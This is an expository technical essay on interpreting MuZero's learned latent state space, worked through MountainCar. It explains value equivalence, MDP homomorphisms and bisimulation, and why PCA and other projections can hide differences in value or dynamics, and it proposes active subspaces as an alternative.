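# Interpreting the latent state space of a learned planning model: what projections and slices preserve and distort

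## What does a planning model such as MuZero learn?

MuZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm from DeepMind that learns a model of its environment by trial and error and, before every move, searches through possible futures inside that model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2019) reported that MuZero matched DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without access to the rules, and set a new state of the art on a benchmark of 57 Atari games.

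The model works on latent states, which are vectors of numbers that the agent computes from its observations. No one specifies in advance what the numbers represent. In the Atari agent, a latent state consists of 256 planes of 6 by 6 numbers, 9,216 in all, so plotting the latent space (the space in which these vectors lie) requires reducing it to a few dimensions. Principal components, t-SNE and UMAP map points to two or three dimensions, while a slice varies a few coordinates and holds the others fixed. How much such a picture can reveal about the agent depends on what the agent learned to encode in the vectors.

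### MountainCar as a decision problem

Researchers describe the tasks such agents face as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the next state (or the probabilities of the possible next states), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

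MountainCar, a test problem from Andrew Moore's 1990 doctoral thesis, is small enough to write out whole. A car with a weak engine sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. Its state has two variables, position x (from −1.2 to 0.6) and velocity v (from −0.07 to 0.07). The driver has three actions: accelerate left, coast, accelerate right. With these coded as a = −1, 0 and 1, the specification in Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a page in the manual of a standard library of test environments, comes to two lines:

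$$v' = v + 0.001\,a - 0.0025\cos(3x), \qquad x' = x + v'$$

The engine adds at most 0.001 to the velocity per step, while gravity takes away up to 0.0025 on the steepest part of the slope. If the car starts at rest on the valley floor and holds full throttle to the right, it stalls at about x = −0.24 and rolls back. To get out, it has to reverse up the left slope first and use the momentum. Each episode starts with the car at rest between x = −0.6 and x = −0.4, and the car receives a reward of −1 for every step. The episode ends when the car reaches x = 0.5 or after 200 steps.

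A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on, and the value of a state under a policy is the return to expect from there:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

With γ = 1, value in MountainCar is minus the expected number of steps to the flag. It can differ sharply between states that look alike. A car at x = 0.3 moving right at 0.05 is about five steps from the flag. A car at the same spot moving left at the same speed cannot stop on the slope, because gravity there is stronger than the engine. It has to go down through the valley and out again.

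### Three functions and a search

A programmer who has the two lines above can plan by simulating them. AlphaZero worked like this: its designers supplied the rules of the game as a simulator, and the program searched through real positions. MuZero has three neural networks in the simulator's place:

$$z^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$$

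The encoder h, which Schrittwieser and colleagues call the representation function, maps the observations up to time t to an initial latent state $z^0$. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f computes a policy **p** and a value v from any latent state. The superscript k counts imagined steps, which do not advance the real environment. From here on, v means this predicted value, not the car's velocity.

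In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained small versions of MuZero on MountainCar, with a latent space of dimension L = 4 or 8. Suppose L = 4 and the car is at rest at x = −0.5. The encoder receives the position and velocity, (−0.5, 0), and outputs four numbers, rescaled so that the smallest is 0 and the largest is 1. To try "left, then right", the program feeds these numbers and the code for "left" to the dynamics function g. This gives four new numbers and a predicted reward, which should be close to −1. The program then feeds the new numbers and the code for "right" to g. For each of the three latent states, the prediction function f outputs a value and three action probabilities. Only the encoder receives the position and velocity. The second and third latent states are called unrolled because they come from applying g repeatedly, without a new observation.

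Trying every sequence of actions would take too long, so MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of latent states from the root $z^0$ over many short simulations. Each simulation has three stages.

1. Selection. The program walks down the existing tree and at each node takes the action with the highest score. The score is the average return found below that action so far, plus a bonus that is larger for actions to which f gives a high probability and that shrinks as the action collects visits.
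2. Expansion. When the walk leaves the tree, one call to g produces a new latent state and its reward, and one call to f produces that state's value and policy.
3. Backup. The program adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the discounted value of the new leaf, and updates the averages at every step of the path with the result.

DeepMind's agents ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. After the simulations, each root action's share of the visits becomes its probability in the search policy, and the agent samples its real move from that policy.

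MuZero's search tree may contain latent states for which no board position exists. AlphaZero used the rules of the game at every node, but MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root, and its search can continue past the end of a game. Schrittwieser and colleagues could omit the other checks because the network soon learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games. This makes such states rare in the search but doesn't give them a meaning.

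### The training objective

The agent trains on episodes that it has played itself. The program picks a moment t in a stored episode, encodes the observations up to that moment, and unrolls g for K steps (five in DeepMind's experiments) with the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares the predicted reward, value and policy with what the episode delivered, and it adds up the errors:

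$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},\,r_t^k)+\ell^v(G_{t+k},\,v_t^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},\,\mathbf{p}_t^k)\Big]+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here u is the reward from the environment, and π is the search policy that the agent computed at that step. The value target G is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the next ten rewards plus a discounted value estimate from the search at the point where those ten end. The last term keeps the network weights θ small. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce this sum, so the encoder changes in whatever way makes the predictions that depend on it more accurate.

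The sum contains no target for the latent state and no observation made after time t. Later observations influence training indirectly, because searches started from them produced π and part of G, but the model is not trained to predict the observations themselves. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), a theoretical study of MuZero-style learning in a classical control setting, describes latent dynamics as learned implicitly, since g improves only through its effect on the predicted rewards, values and actions at later steps.

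Many other world models have a training target for observations. The generic design in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) includes a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into observations "for learning and interpretation". MuZero has no decoder, but in a model that has one, researchers can investigate what a latent state stands for by decoding it and looking at the result.

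### Value equivalence

The principle behind this design is value equivalence. A model is value equivalent to the environment if it yields the right rewards and values, whether or not it reproduces anything else. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea exact with the Bellman operator, the basic step in computing values. For a policy π, this operator takes any guess v about how much each state is worth and returns the expected immediate reward plus the discounted guess at the next state:

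$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. Many models generally satisfy this condition, but fewer do as the sets grow, until only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues bound how fast this happens when the rewards are known. For an environment with 10 states and 3 actions, the possible transition tables form a 270-dimensional space. Equivalence for three independent policies and two independent functions leaves up to 240 of those dimensions undetermined, and with the same policies the bound reaches zero only with ten independent functions.

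*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) restates the earlier result that models such as MuZero can disregard aspects of the environment that are irrelevant to the task. In a racing game, for example, the model need not use capacity to represent clouds drifting in the background. But this makes the model harder to interpret, because MuZero's internal state has, in the words of Schrittwieser and colleagues, "no semantics of environment state attached to it".

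The count above understates MuZero's freedom, because it covers models defined over the environment's own states, whereas MuZero also learns the states themselves. If φ is any invertible map from the latent space to itself, we can apply φ to the encoder's output, have g and f undo φ before they compute, and have g apply φ again to the latent state it returns. The predicted rewards, values and policies stay the same, but each latent state z becomes φ(z). The penalty on large weights, the limited size of the networks and the rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 rule out some of these maps and make others more likely. But they don't favor one ordering of the coordinates over another, at least in the plain fully connected networks that de Vries and colleagues used, because swapping two coordinates only rearranges the weights. The third coordinate in one training run may therefore represent what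 the first represents in another.

The same freedom allows encoded and unrolled latent states to differ. Suppose the agent encodes a situation and unrolls three actions in its model to get one vector, then takes the same actions and encodes what it observes to get another. Both vectors describe the same moment and have the same training targets for value and policy. But no term in the loss requires them to be equal, since f can return the same outputs at two distant points. De Vries and colleagues found that the two diverge in trained agents.

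Training may also fail to achieve value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two small control tasks, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the discounted rewards the learned model predicted for a policy with those the real environment gave. The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and its errors grew as the policy diverged from the one that had collected the training data. During search, the probabilities from f reduce the problem by steering simulations towards actions for which the model is more accurate. A latent state that these simulations rarely reach can therefore have a value that is wrong as well as hard to interpret.

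### Agents that plan in latent space today

Researchers still use and extend the design. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) presents COMET, an agent that runs its whole tree search in latent space but divides the latent state into slots for separate objects. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) uses MuZero's h, g and f for the upper level of a planner whose steps vary in length.

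Much current work on robots and other continuous control problems builds on TD-MPC2 (Hansen et al., 2024); one example is *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026). *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) counts this family among the value-equivalent, MuZero-style methods because its reward and value networks train on unrolled latent states. Unlike MuZero, TD-MPC2 adds a consistency loss on the latent states, which matters for interpretation because, without such a loss, MuZero's encoded and unrolled states can diverge.

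*RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a robot model that predicts the features a frozen, separately trained video encoder would produce. It scores a plan by how close the predicted features are to those of a picture of the goal. Its planner therefore uses distance in latent space, whereas MuZero's search never measures the distance between two latent states.

### What the learned functions mean

Although single coordinates and distances have no fixed meaning in MuZero, the learned functions have meaning through the situations they apply to. In MountainCar, the value function represents which combinations of position and velocity the agent rates as close to the flag and which as far from it. The policy represents which of the three actions the agent prefers in each of those situations. The dynamics function captures which rewards, values and preferred actions come next if, for example, the car accelerates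 left from a given situation. These meanings survive the relabelling by φ described above because they depend on the three networks in combination, not on where a vector sits in the latent space.

A picture, by contrast, shows where the vectors are. De Vries and colleagues drew their latent spaces with principal components, a linear method, and explained in passing that non-linear reduction carries "the risk of altering the semantics of the MDP models". Drawing the picture does not change the agent's h, g or f, but it can change what a viewer concludes about values, preferred actions and successors.

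## What must a picture preserve to keep the meaning of a learned function?

Researchers usually visualize neural networks with non-linear methods such as Stochastic Neighbour Embedding, the forerunner of t-SNE, but De Vries and colleagues chose linear projections to avoid altering the model's semantics. They give this reason in a single sentence while discussing related work, and they do not define "semantics". No experiment in the paper tests the claim, and they did not compare linear and non-linear projections of the same agent.

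A trained MuZero model is itself a Markov decision process (MDP) whose states are latent states. The function g gives the transitions and rewards, and f gives a value and a policy for each state. On a natural reading, these functions are the model's semantics, and a picture alters the semantics if a viewer cannot read the functions off it correctly.

### When a viewer can read values off a picture

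Let p be a projection, a map from the latent space to the two or three dimensions of the picture (the bold **p** of the policy is unrelated). The fibre of a point in the picture is the set of all latent states that p sends there. Write V(z) for the value that f returns at the latent state z. A viewer can read V off the picture only if some function W, defined on the picture, satisfies

$$V(z) = W(p(z)) \quad \text{for every latent state } z.$$

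W is in effect the coloring of the picture. It exists exactly when V is constant on each fibre. If W exists, latent states with the same p(z) have the same value. Conversely, if V is constant on each fibre, we can define W at a point as the value shared by all latent states in that point's fibre. The same criterion applies to the policy, with three action probabilities in place of one value.

An invented example with L = 4 shows how a projection can fail. Suppose the value function is

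$$V(z) = -50\,(z_1^2 + z_2^2 + z_3^2 + z_4^2)$$

and the picture plots only the first two coordinates. The latent states A = (0, 1, 0.2, 0.4) and B = (0, 1, 0.8, 0.4) both land on the point (0, 1). The value of A is −60 and the value of B is −90, so in MountainCar one is 60 steps from the flag and the other 90. No color is right for both. The average, −75, is wrong for each by 15 steps, and any other choice is wrong by more than 15 for one of them.

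The projection in this example is linear, and no other linear projection from four dimensions to three or fewer preserves this V over the whole latent space. Any such projection discards at least one direction d, so moving from z to z + td leaves the point in the picture where it was. But the sum of squares changes by 2t(z·d) + t²‖d‖², which cannot be zero for every t. The single non-linear coordinate q(z) = z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄² does preserve V, since V = −50q. Whether a projection is linear therefore does not determine whether it preserves a value function.

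In practice, the criterion has to hold only on the reachable set, the latent states that the trained networks can output. If p sends each of these states to a different point, every function meets the criterion, even if p merges many vectors that the agent never produces.

The other qualification concerns scatter plots. Among a thousand encoded situations, probably no two land on exactly the same spot, so the criterion holds trivially, with a lookup table as W. But viewers who see a yellow region conclude that the situations in it have high values. That conclusion is sound only if latent states that land close together have similar values, so the useful quantity is how much V varies among the latent states that land in a small patch of the picture. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) addresses the same difficulty in simplifying decision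 processes. It studies approximate merging because exact merging offers nothing in environments where no two situations are exactly alike.

### Rewards and next points

In a picture of the dynamics function, the present point and the action must also determine the next point. Suppose the action "accelerate right" takes A to (0, 1, 0.3, 0.4) and B to (0.6, 1, 0, 0.4). In the picture, the same action from the same point (0, 1) leads to both (0, 1) and (0.6, 1). A viewer could easily conclude that the action has a random outcome, although the model is deterministic and the outcome depends on coordinates that the picture leaves out.

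To rule this out, the next point and the reward must depend only on the present point and the action. Write $g_z$ for the part of g that returns the next latent state and $g_r$ for the part that returns the reward. There must be functions G and R on the picture such that, for every latent state z and action a,

$$p(g_z(z,a)) = G(p(z),a), \qquad g_r(z,a) = R(p(z),a).$$

A map that satisfies both equations is a homomorphism. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this idea from the theory of finite automata to decision processes. Under a homomorphism, taking a step in the large process and then mapping the result gives the same state as mapping first and then taking the step in the small process. If transitions are random, the probability of moving to a small state must equal the total probability of moving to the large states that map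 to it. MuZero's g has only one outcome per action, so this condition reduces to the first equation above.

In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) write the condition in terms of fibres and prove that value functions and several other properties carry over between two processes connected by a homomorphism. They call the condition a strong requirement, which not every useful simplification satisfies.

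Bisimulation expresses the same idea as a relation between states. Two states can be equivalent only if every action gives the same reward from both and the same probability of reaching each class of equivalent states. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where two views can be equivalent if the dishes are in the same places and equally dirty, even if the wallpaper differs. If a homomorphism does not rename actions, its fibres are the classes of a bisimulation. Ravindran proved more generally that a bisimulation between two decision processes exists exactly when a third process is a homomorphic image of both.

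Ravindran's definition also allows the map to rename actions differently in different states. His example is a grid symmetric about its diagonal, so that going east from one square is equivalent to going north from its mirror image. Folding the grid along the diagonal preserves every optimal value. But in a picture of the folded grid, an arrow labelled "east" would be wrong for half the original squares unless the labels changed as well.

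### Which coordinates a picture can drop

Ravindran gives an exact rule for pictures that omit coordinates. One keeps the coordinates that affect the reward, then repeatedly adds those that affect the next value of any coordinate already kept, until there are none left to add. His example is a robot that delivers coffee on a rainy day, described by three yes-or-no features: whether it has coffee, is at the office, and has an umbrella. The umbrella affects neither the reward nor the other two features, so one can drop it without error, treating "get umbrella" as "do nothing". The location has to stay because the robot earns its reward only for delivering coffee at the office.

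In MountainCar, the rule keeps both variables, because position determines when the episode ends and the next position depends on velocity. The rule probably keeps every coordinate of a trained agent's latent space too. The networks that de Vries and colleagues trained are fully connected, so each coordinate of the next latent state generally depends on every coordinate of the current one. Dropping a coordinate is then exact only if the remaining coordinates determine it on the reachable set, or if the weights happen to cancel its effect.

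### Why values need their own check

A homomorphism preserves optimal values, as Ravindran proved by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, two merged states have equal values because their rewards are equal. If merged states have equal values with m − 1 steps left, they also have equal values with m steps left, because their rewards are equal and they have the same chance of reaching each class of merged states.

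In MuZero, this theorem covers only the values that one could compute from the model's own rewards and transitions. The values that a viewer sees come from f, a separate network, and may differ from these. In an extreme case, a MountainCar model might predict a reward of −1 for every step from every latent state, including steps past the flag. A picture that sends the entire latent space to a single point would then satisfy both equations of a homomorphism, even if f still returned −60 for A and −90 for B. For a MuZero agent, one therefore has to check the value and the policy on the fibres separately from the dynamics.

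States with the same value can have different dynamics. A car at rest on the left slope and a car crossing the valley floor can be the same number of steps from the flag, although the same action takes them to different places. If a picture put both states at one point, its color could show their value correctly, but it would need two arrows to show where that action leads.

How much a picture must preserve depends on what the viewer wants to read from it. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted ways of merging states into five types by what the merged states have in common. Walsh, Li and Littman restate these types in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* and say which are safe for planning. The table lists the five types from the strictest condition to the loosest.

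| Merged states agree on | Does planning with the merged states always give an optimal policy? |
|---|---|
| rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | yes |
| the value of every action, under any policy | yes |
| the value of every action, under the optimal policy | yes |
| the best action and its value | yes |
| the best action only | no |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with a small grid world whose states have four variables: coordinates X and Y, a color and a counter. Preserving all optimal action values requires X, Y and the color. X and Y are enough to preserve the best action and its value, and X alone is enough to preserve the best action. Yet a standard planning algorithm given only X finds a suboptimal policy, because it compares values and X does not determine them.

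The same holds for pictures of MuZero. A map colored by preferred action can be right at every point and still be useless for following the search, because the search adds up rewards and values along imagined paths. Tracing those paths on the picture requires the condition in the first row and a separate check of f.

### Relabelling the latent space

None of these conditions mentions linearity, and the relabelling by φ described earlier shows that a non-linear map can leave all of a model's predictions intact. With the invertible map written as k, the relabelled networks are as follows, where k acts on the latent state that g returns and leaves the reward alone:

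$$h' = k\circ h, \qquad g' = k\circ g\circ k^{-1}, \qquad f' = f\circ k^{-1}$$

Each latent state z becomes k(z), while the predicted rewards, values and policies stay the same. Monte Carlo tree search uses only these predictions, so it builds the same tree with either model and, given the same random draws, chooses the same moves. In Ravindran's terms, the two models are isomorphic, meaning they are the same decision process with different names for the states.

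Cubing each coordinate is one such map. It is non-linear and invertible, and it leaves 0 and 1 in place, so the new latent states still run from 0 to 1 as MuZero's rescaling requires. It takes A to (0, 1, 0.008, 0.064) and B to (0, 1, 0.512, 0.064). Coloring the new points with V∘k⁻¹ gives −60 and −90, as before. An invertible non-linear map therefore loses nothing, as long as the functions are rewritten for the new coordinates.

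This shows that non-linearity does not by itself destroy the function's meaning, but reducing the number of dimensions still can. Any continuous map from a full four-dimensional region into three dimensions sends at least two different points to the same place. A picture can avoid this only if the set of reachable states is low-dimensional enough to fit, or if the map is discontinuous and separates states that were close together.

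Relabelling also weakens the case for linear projections. A linear projection keeps straight lines straight, or shrinks them to points, and keeps the midpoint of two latent states halfway between their images. Cubing does not preserve these properties. The state M = (0, 1, 0.5, 0.4) lies halfway between A and B, but after cubing it lies only 23 percent of the way from A to B, although its value is −70.5 in both models. Two agents that agree on every prediction can therefore have different midpoints and distances, so a linear projection preserves geometry that the predictions do not determine.

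*Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* (Havens, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2019) shows that good planning does not determine the latent geometry either. The researchers trained a latent model only to predict rewards over several steps. One test environment had up to 15 pendulums, only one of which earned reward, and the agent had to represent them all in three numbers. They proved that if the average squared prediction error over H steps never exceeds ε², exact planning in the latent space comes within 2ε√H of the best achievable return over those steps. The bound depends only on predicted rewards, so a relabelled version of the model has the same guarantee.

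*Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental evidence from generative models, which learn to produce data from latent variables. Models trained from scratch on the same gene-activity data had similar-looking clusters, but the distances between the clusters changed considerably from run to run. Syrota and colleagues proved that straight-line distances in such a latent space are not unique unless the decoder is forced to have zero curvature. They instead decode a path between two latent states and measure its length in the data space, which gives the same answer after any smooth relabelling. MuZero has no decoder, but one can easily construct an analogous measure by running two latent states through the same action sequences and comparing the predicted rewards, values and policies. Relabelling by k leaves all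 of these unchanged.

Some training objectives fix more of the geometry. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that a model trained to predict its own latent states recovers the true underlying variables up to an affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift). The proof assumes that the prediction errors are Gaussian, that the encoder is invertible on the data and that the predictions cover the latent space. An affine map preserves straight lines and midpoints, so those in such a model's latent space would correspond to straight lines and midpoints in the true variables. MuZero's objective has no such latent-prediction term. An objective can also impose the wrong geometry. The experiments in *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) forced latent states to follow a chosen distribution, and paths were distorted when its shape did not match that of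 the true variables' distribution.

### The reply from the next layer

A defender of linear projections can answer that the relabelled model is hypothetical, whereas the picture shows one particular trained network. In that network, the next layer works on the latent state linearly. In the agents of de Vries and colleagues, h, g and f each have two layers with 32 hidden units. The first layer of f computes 32 weighted sums of the latent coordinates and passes each through a fixed curve. The first layer of g does the same with the latent state joined to a code for the action. If we cube the latent states, f must first take cube roots. The cube root's slope grows without limit near 0, but a network of this type has bounded slopes, so in general it can only approximate the function it now needs.

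The reply is correct, and it narrows the relabelling argument. Predictions alone are compatible with every invertible relabelling k, but a given architecture rules some of them out. The network's weighted sums keep straight lines in the latent space straight, so the geometry of that space reflects how this network computes its outputs, even though another network could compute the same outputs differently.

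An affine map of the latent space keeps straight lines straight but can change distances. If the agent did not rescale its latent states, its layers could absorb any such map exactly. The last layers of h and g would output the transformed vectors, and the first layers of g and f would have weights adjusted to compensate. The map could stretch one direction a hundredfold without changing any prediction, but this would change the principal components, which rank directions by how much the points vary along them. MuZero's rescaling rules out most of these maps, though it still allows reordering the coordinates or replacing every z with 1 − z.

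The reply also overstates what a linear picture preserves. The first layer receives all four coordinates, but a linear projection to two or three dimensions discards at least one direction that the weighted sums generally depend on. A and B differ by 0.6 in the third coordinate, so a hidden unit with weight w on that coordinate receives inputs that differ by 0.6w. Because of that difference, f computes −60 for one and −90 for the other, but the linear picture shows both as a single dot.

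## What do linear projections and principal components keep, and what do they lose?

A linear projection from a latent space to a two-dimensional plot discards some directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), the best-known linear method, discards those along which a given set of points varies least.

### The PCA procedure

The procedure starts from a list of N latent states, for instance all those that the encoder produced during a hundred episodes.

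1. Centre the points: compute the average state z̄ and subtract it from every state.
2. Form the covariance matrix S, an L by L table. The entries on its diagonal are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how far two coordinates rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S, the directions w that S stretches without turning. They are perpendicular to each other, and the eigenvalue λ of each one equals the variance of the points along it.
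4. Project: keep the two or three eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix W, and plot each state's coordinates along them.

$$S=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (z_i-\bar z)(z_i-\bar z)^\top,\qquad S\,w_j=\lambda_j w_j,\qquad p(z)=W^\top(z-\bar z)$$

Suppose a model with L = 2 has four latent states, (8, 5), (8, 3), (2, 5) and (2, 3). Their average is (5, 4), so the centred states are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first coordinate has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The first principal component is therefore the direction of the first coordinate. Projecting the centred states onto this direction puts two of them at 3 and two at −3, and keeps 9/(9 + 1) = 90 percent of the variance, the most that any single direction can keep.

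The principal components depend on the list of states as well as on the agent. Encoded states and unrolled states from the same agent generally give different axes, so two pictures are comparable only if they use the same W and z̄. The sign of each eigenvector is arbitrary, so the same data can produce a picture or its mirror image.

### What every linear map preserves

Besides preserving straight lines and midpoints, any linear map, including one from PCA, keeps parallel lines parallel. A state a third of the way from one state to another stays a third of the way along in the picture, unless those two states land on the same point. If an action shifts every latent state by the same vector, it appears in the picture as parallel arrows of equal length. The average of a group of states also lands on the average of their dots.

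A linear projection loses all variation along the directions it discards. With L = 4 and a flat picture, the fibre of each dot, meaning the set of latent vectors that project to it, is a plane. The latent state of DeepMind's Atari agent has 9,216 numbers, so each fibre in a flat picture of it has 9,214 dimensions. Among the four states above, (8, 5) and (8, 3) share a dot because the projection discards the direction in which they differ.

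Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019), in *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, give examples of structure that projections hide. Points spread through a ball and points spread only over its surface are hard to tell apart once projected. In a simulated five-dimensional set of pollen measurements, a small cluster of points at the centre spells the word "EUREKA". In ordinary projections, the points in front of and behind this cluster generally hide it.

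In their third example, they trained classifiers on measurements of wine and drew the regions that each classifier assigned to each group. With five variables, the boundary between the groups looked almost straight in projections, but the points near the centre of the space showed that it was curved. With three variables, the projection hid that one group's region was a ball. A picture of where an agent's policy prefers "left" to "right" can mislead in the same way, because dots from different depths overlap along the border.

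### Which distances to trust

Linear projections do offer one guarantee about distance, provided that the picture's axes are perpendicular and have the same scale as the latent space. Split the difference between two latent states z and z′ into a part along the kept directions and a remainder r perpendicular to them. By Pythagoras' theorem,

$$\lVert z-z'\rVert^2=\lVert W^\top(z-z')\rVert^2+\lVert r\rVert^2 .$$

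The first term on the right is the squared distance in the picture. The second is never negative, so an orthogonal projection never increases a distance. If two dots are 0.5 apart, their latent states are at least 0.5 apart. But dots that coincide can represent latent states that differ by any amount along the discarded directions. For example, the states A = (0, 1, 0.2, 0.4) and B = (0, 1, 0.8, 0.4) coincide in a plot of the first two coordinates but are 0.6 apart in the latent space.

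If a line in the picture separates two groups of dots, a flat boundary also separates the corresponding groups of latent states. But dots that are close together in the picture may represent latent states that are far apart, so when two paths cross, the agent need not have passed through the same latent state twice.

The average squared distance between two randomly drawn states is twice the total variance, so a picture that keeps 90 percent of the variance also keeps 90 percent of the average squared distance. An individual pair can still lose all of its distance, as (8, 5) and (8, 3) do when the picture keeps only the first coordinate.

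Rescaling the axes breaks the rule that a distance in the picture is a lower bound on the distance in the latent space. If the latent states have a standard deviation of 0.5 along the first component and 0.005 along the second, a plotting program that stretches both axes to fill a square frame magnifies the second axis a hundred times more than the first. Two states that differ by 0.01 along the second component then appear as far apart as two that differ by 1 along the first. Whitening, an option in many PCA programs, has a similar effect because it divides each component by its standard deviation. Using one scale for all axes avoids the problem, and dividing every distance in the picture by the largest stretch factor restores the lower bound. If the researcher standardizes the coordinates before running PCA, the rule holds for distances between the standardized states but not between the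 original ones.

Even a genuine separation does not imply a difference in value, since V may be constant along the direction that separates the two states.

### Variance is not relevance

Suppose the value function for the four states is V = 5·z₂. The states (8, 5) and (2, 5) then have value 25, and (8, 3) and (2, 3) have value 15. The first principal component keeps 90 percent of the variance of the latent states, but it puts (8, 5) and (8, 3) on one dot and (2, 5) and (2, 3) on the other. The best single color for either dot is the one for 20, the average over all four states, so the plot shows none of the variation in V. The second component has only 10 percent of the variance but would show V perfectly.

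The true state of MountainCar has the same problem. If the car's states are spread evenly over their allowed ranges, position has a variance of 0.27 and velocity a variance of about 0.0016. A one-dimensional PCA plot would show position alone and keep 99.4 percent of the variance. The two cars at x = 0.3 described earlier, one moving right and the other left, would appear as the same dot even though their values differ sharply. If we measured velocity in units a hundredth of the size, velocity would account for 98 percent of the variance, and PCA would discard position instead.

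An encoder sets its own scale, so velocity may account for more of the variance in a trained agent's latent state than in the raw numbers. But experiments on other networks show that training does not make a feature's variance match its importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to report both without error, even on new lists.

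Although the two features had equal roles in the task, the last hidden layer represented them very unequally. *Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard feature for around 5 percent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with no visible trace of the hard one. A viewer might well have concluded that the network computed only the easy feature.

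To measure the loss, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the layer's output with its leading principal components and ran the rest of the network. With two components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard one moved to even later components. One can make the same replacement inside a running planner.

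They also pushed the layer's output along the direction associated with each feature. A large enough push flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answers about the other feature. The hard feature needed a much smaller push. As in V = 5·z₂, the points vary little along a direction to which the output is very sensitive.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning. When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest arose mainly because the hard feature can be computed in several ways, which spread its variance over several patterns. Once they counted all patterns of the four relevant entries, the gap disappeared in the networks that had learned the hard feature first. Features present in 10 percent of the training data also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it.

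The bias does not always favor the simple feature. In one set of experiments on residual networks (image classifiers with shortcut connections between layers), an object's shape accounted for more of the variance than its color, although color was easier to learn. The Adam optimizer with moderate dropout, a common combination, produced a slight bias towards the hard feature by the end of training. These networks were all classifiers, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to planning agents. But the results remove the main reason for treating the leading components as the important ones. If a planning agent behaved similarly, the first two or three components could easily miss a rare but decisive feature, such as whether the car has just enough speed to clear the hill.

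### Choosing directions by their effect on the value

A linear projection can also take the function into account. In the method of active subspaces, one averages over the gradients of V instead of over the positions of the points. The gradient ∇V(z) lists how fast V changes as each latent coordinate increases, and a program can compute it for a MuZero agent by backpropagation through f. One then forms the matrix

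$$C=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla V(z)\,\nabla V(z)^\top\big]$$

by averaging over a sample of latent states, and projects onto its leading eigenvectors. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* describes the computation as similar to PCA on the gradients.

Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, proved that each eigenvalue of C equals the mean squared slope of the function along its eigenvector:

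$$\lambda_j=w_j^\top C\,w_j=\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla V\cdot w_j)^2\big].$$

If all the discarded eigenvalues of C are zero, any two points with the same projection have the same value of V, so V can be read off the projection. For V = 5·z₂, the gradient is (0, 5) everywhere, so C has a single non-zero entry, 25, and its leading eigenvector lies along z₂. Projecting onto z₂ therefore shows V without error, even though PCA would rank that direction last.

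A function of several variables can vary along a single direction that is not a coordinate axis. Constantine and colleagues use the example exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), which varies only along (0.7, 0.3). A single gradient is enough to find that direction, while standard measures rank x₁ above x₂ but don't show that the function is one-dimensional.

Engineers use active subspaces to simplify models with many inputs, as in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026). In *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, Constantine and Diaz (2015) show how to check the result, using a seven-input formula for a piston's cycle time. They plotted cycle time against the first active direction for 500 random input samples. The points scattered around a clear trend, and a plot with two directions captured more of the relationship.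 One can plot an agent's values in the same way, and the scatter around the curve shows how much of V the plot has lost.

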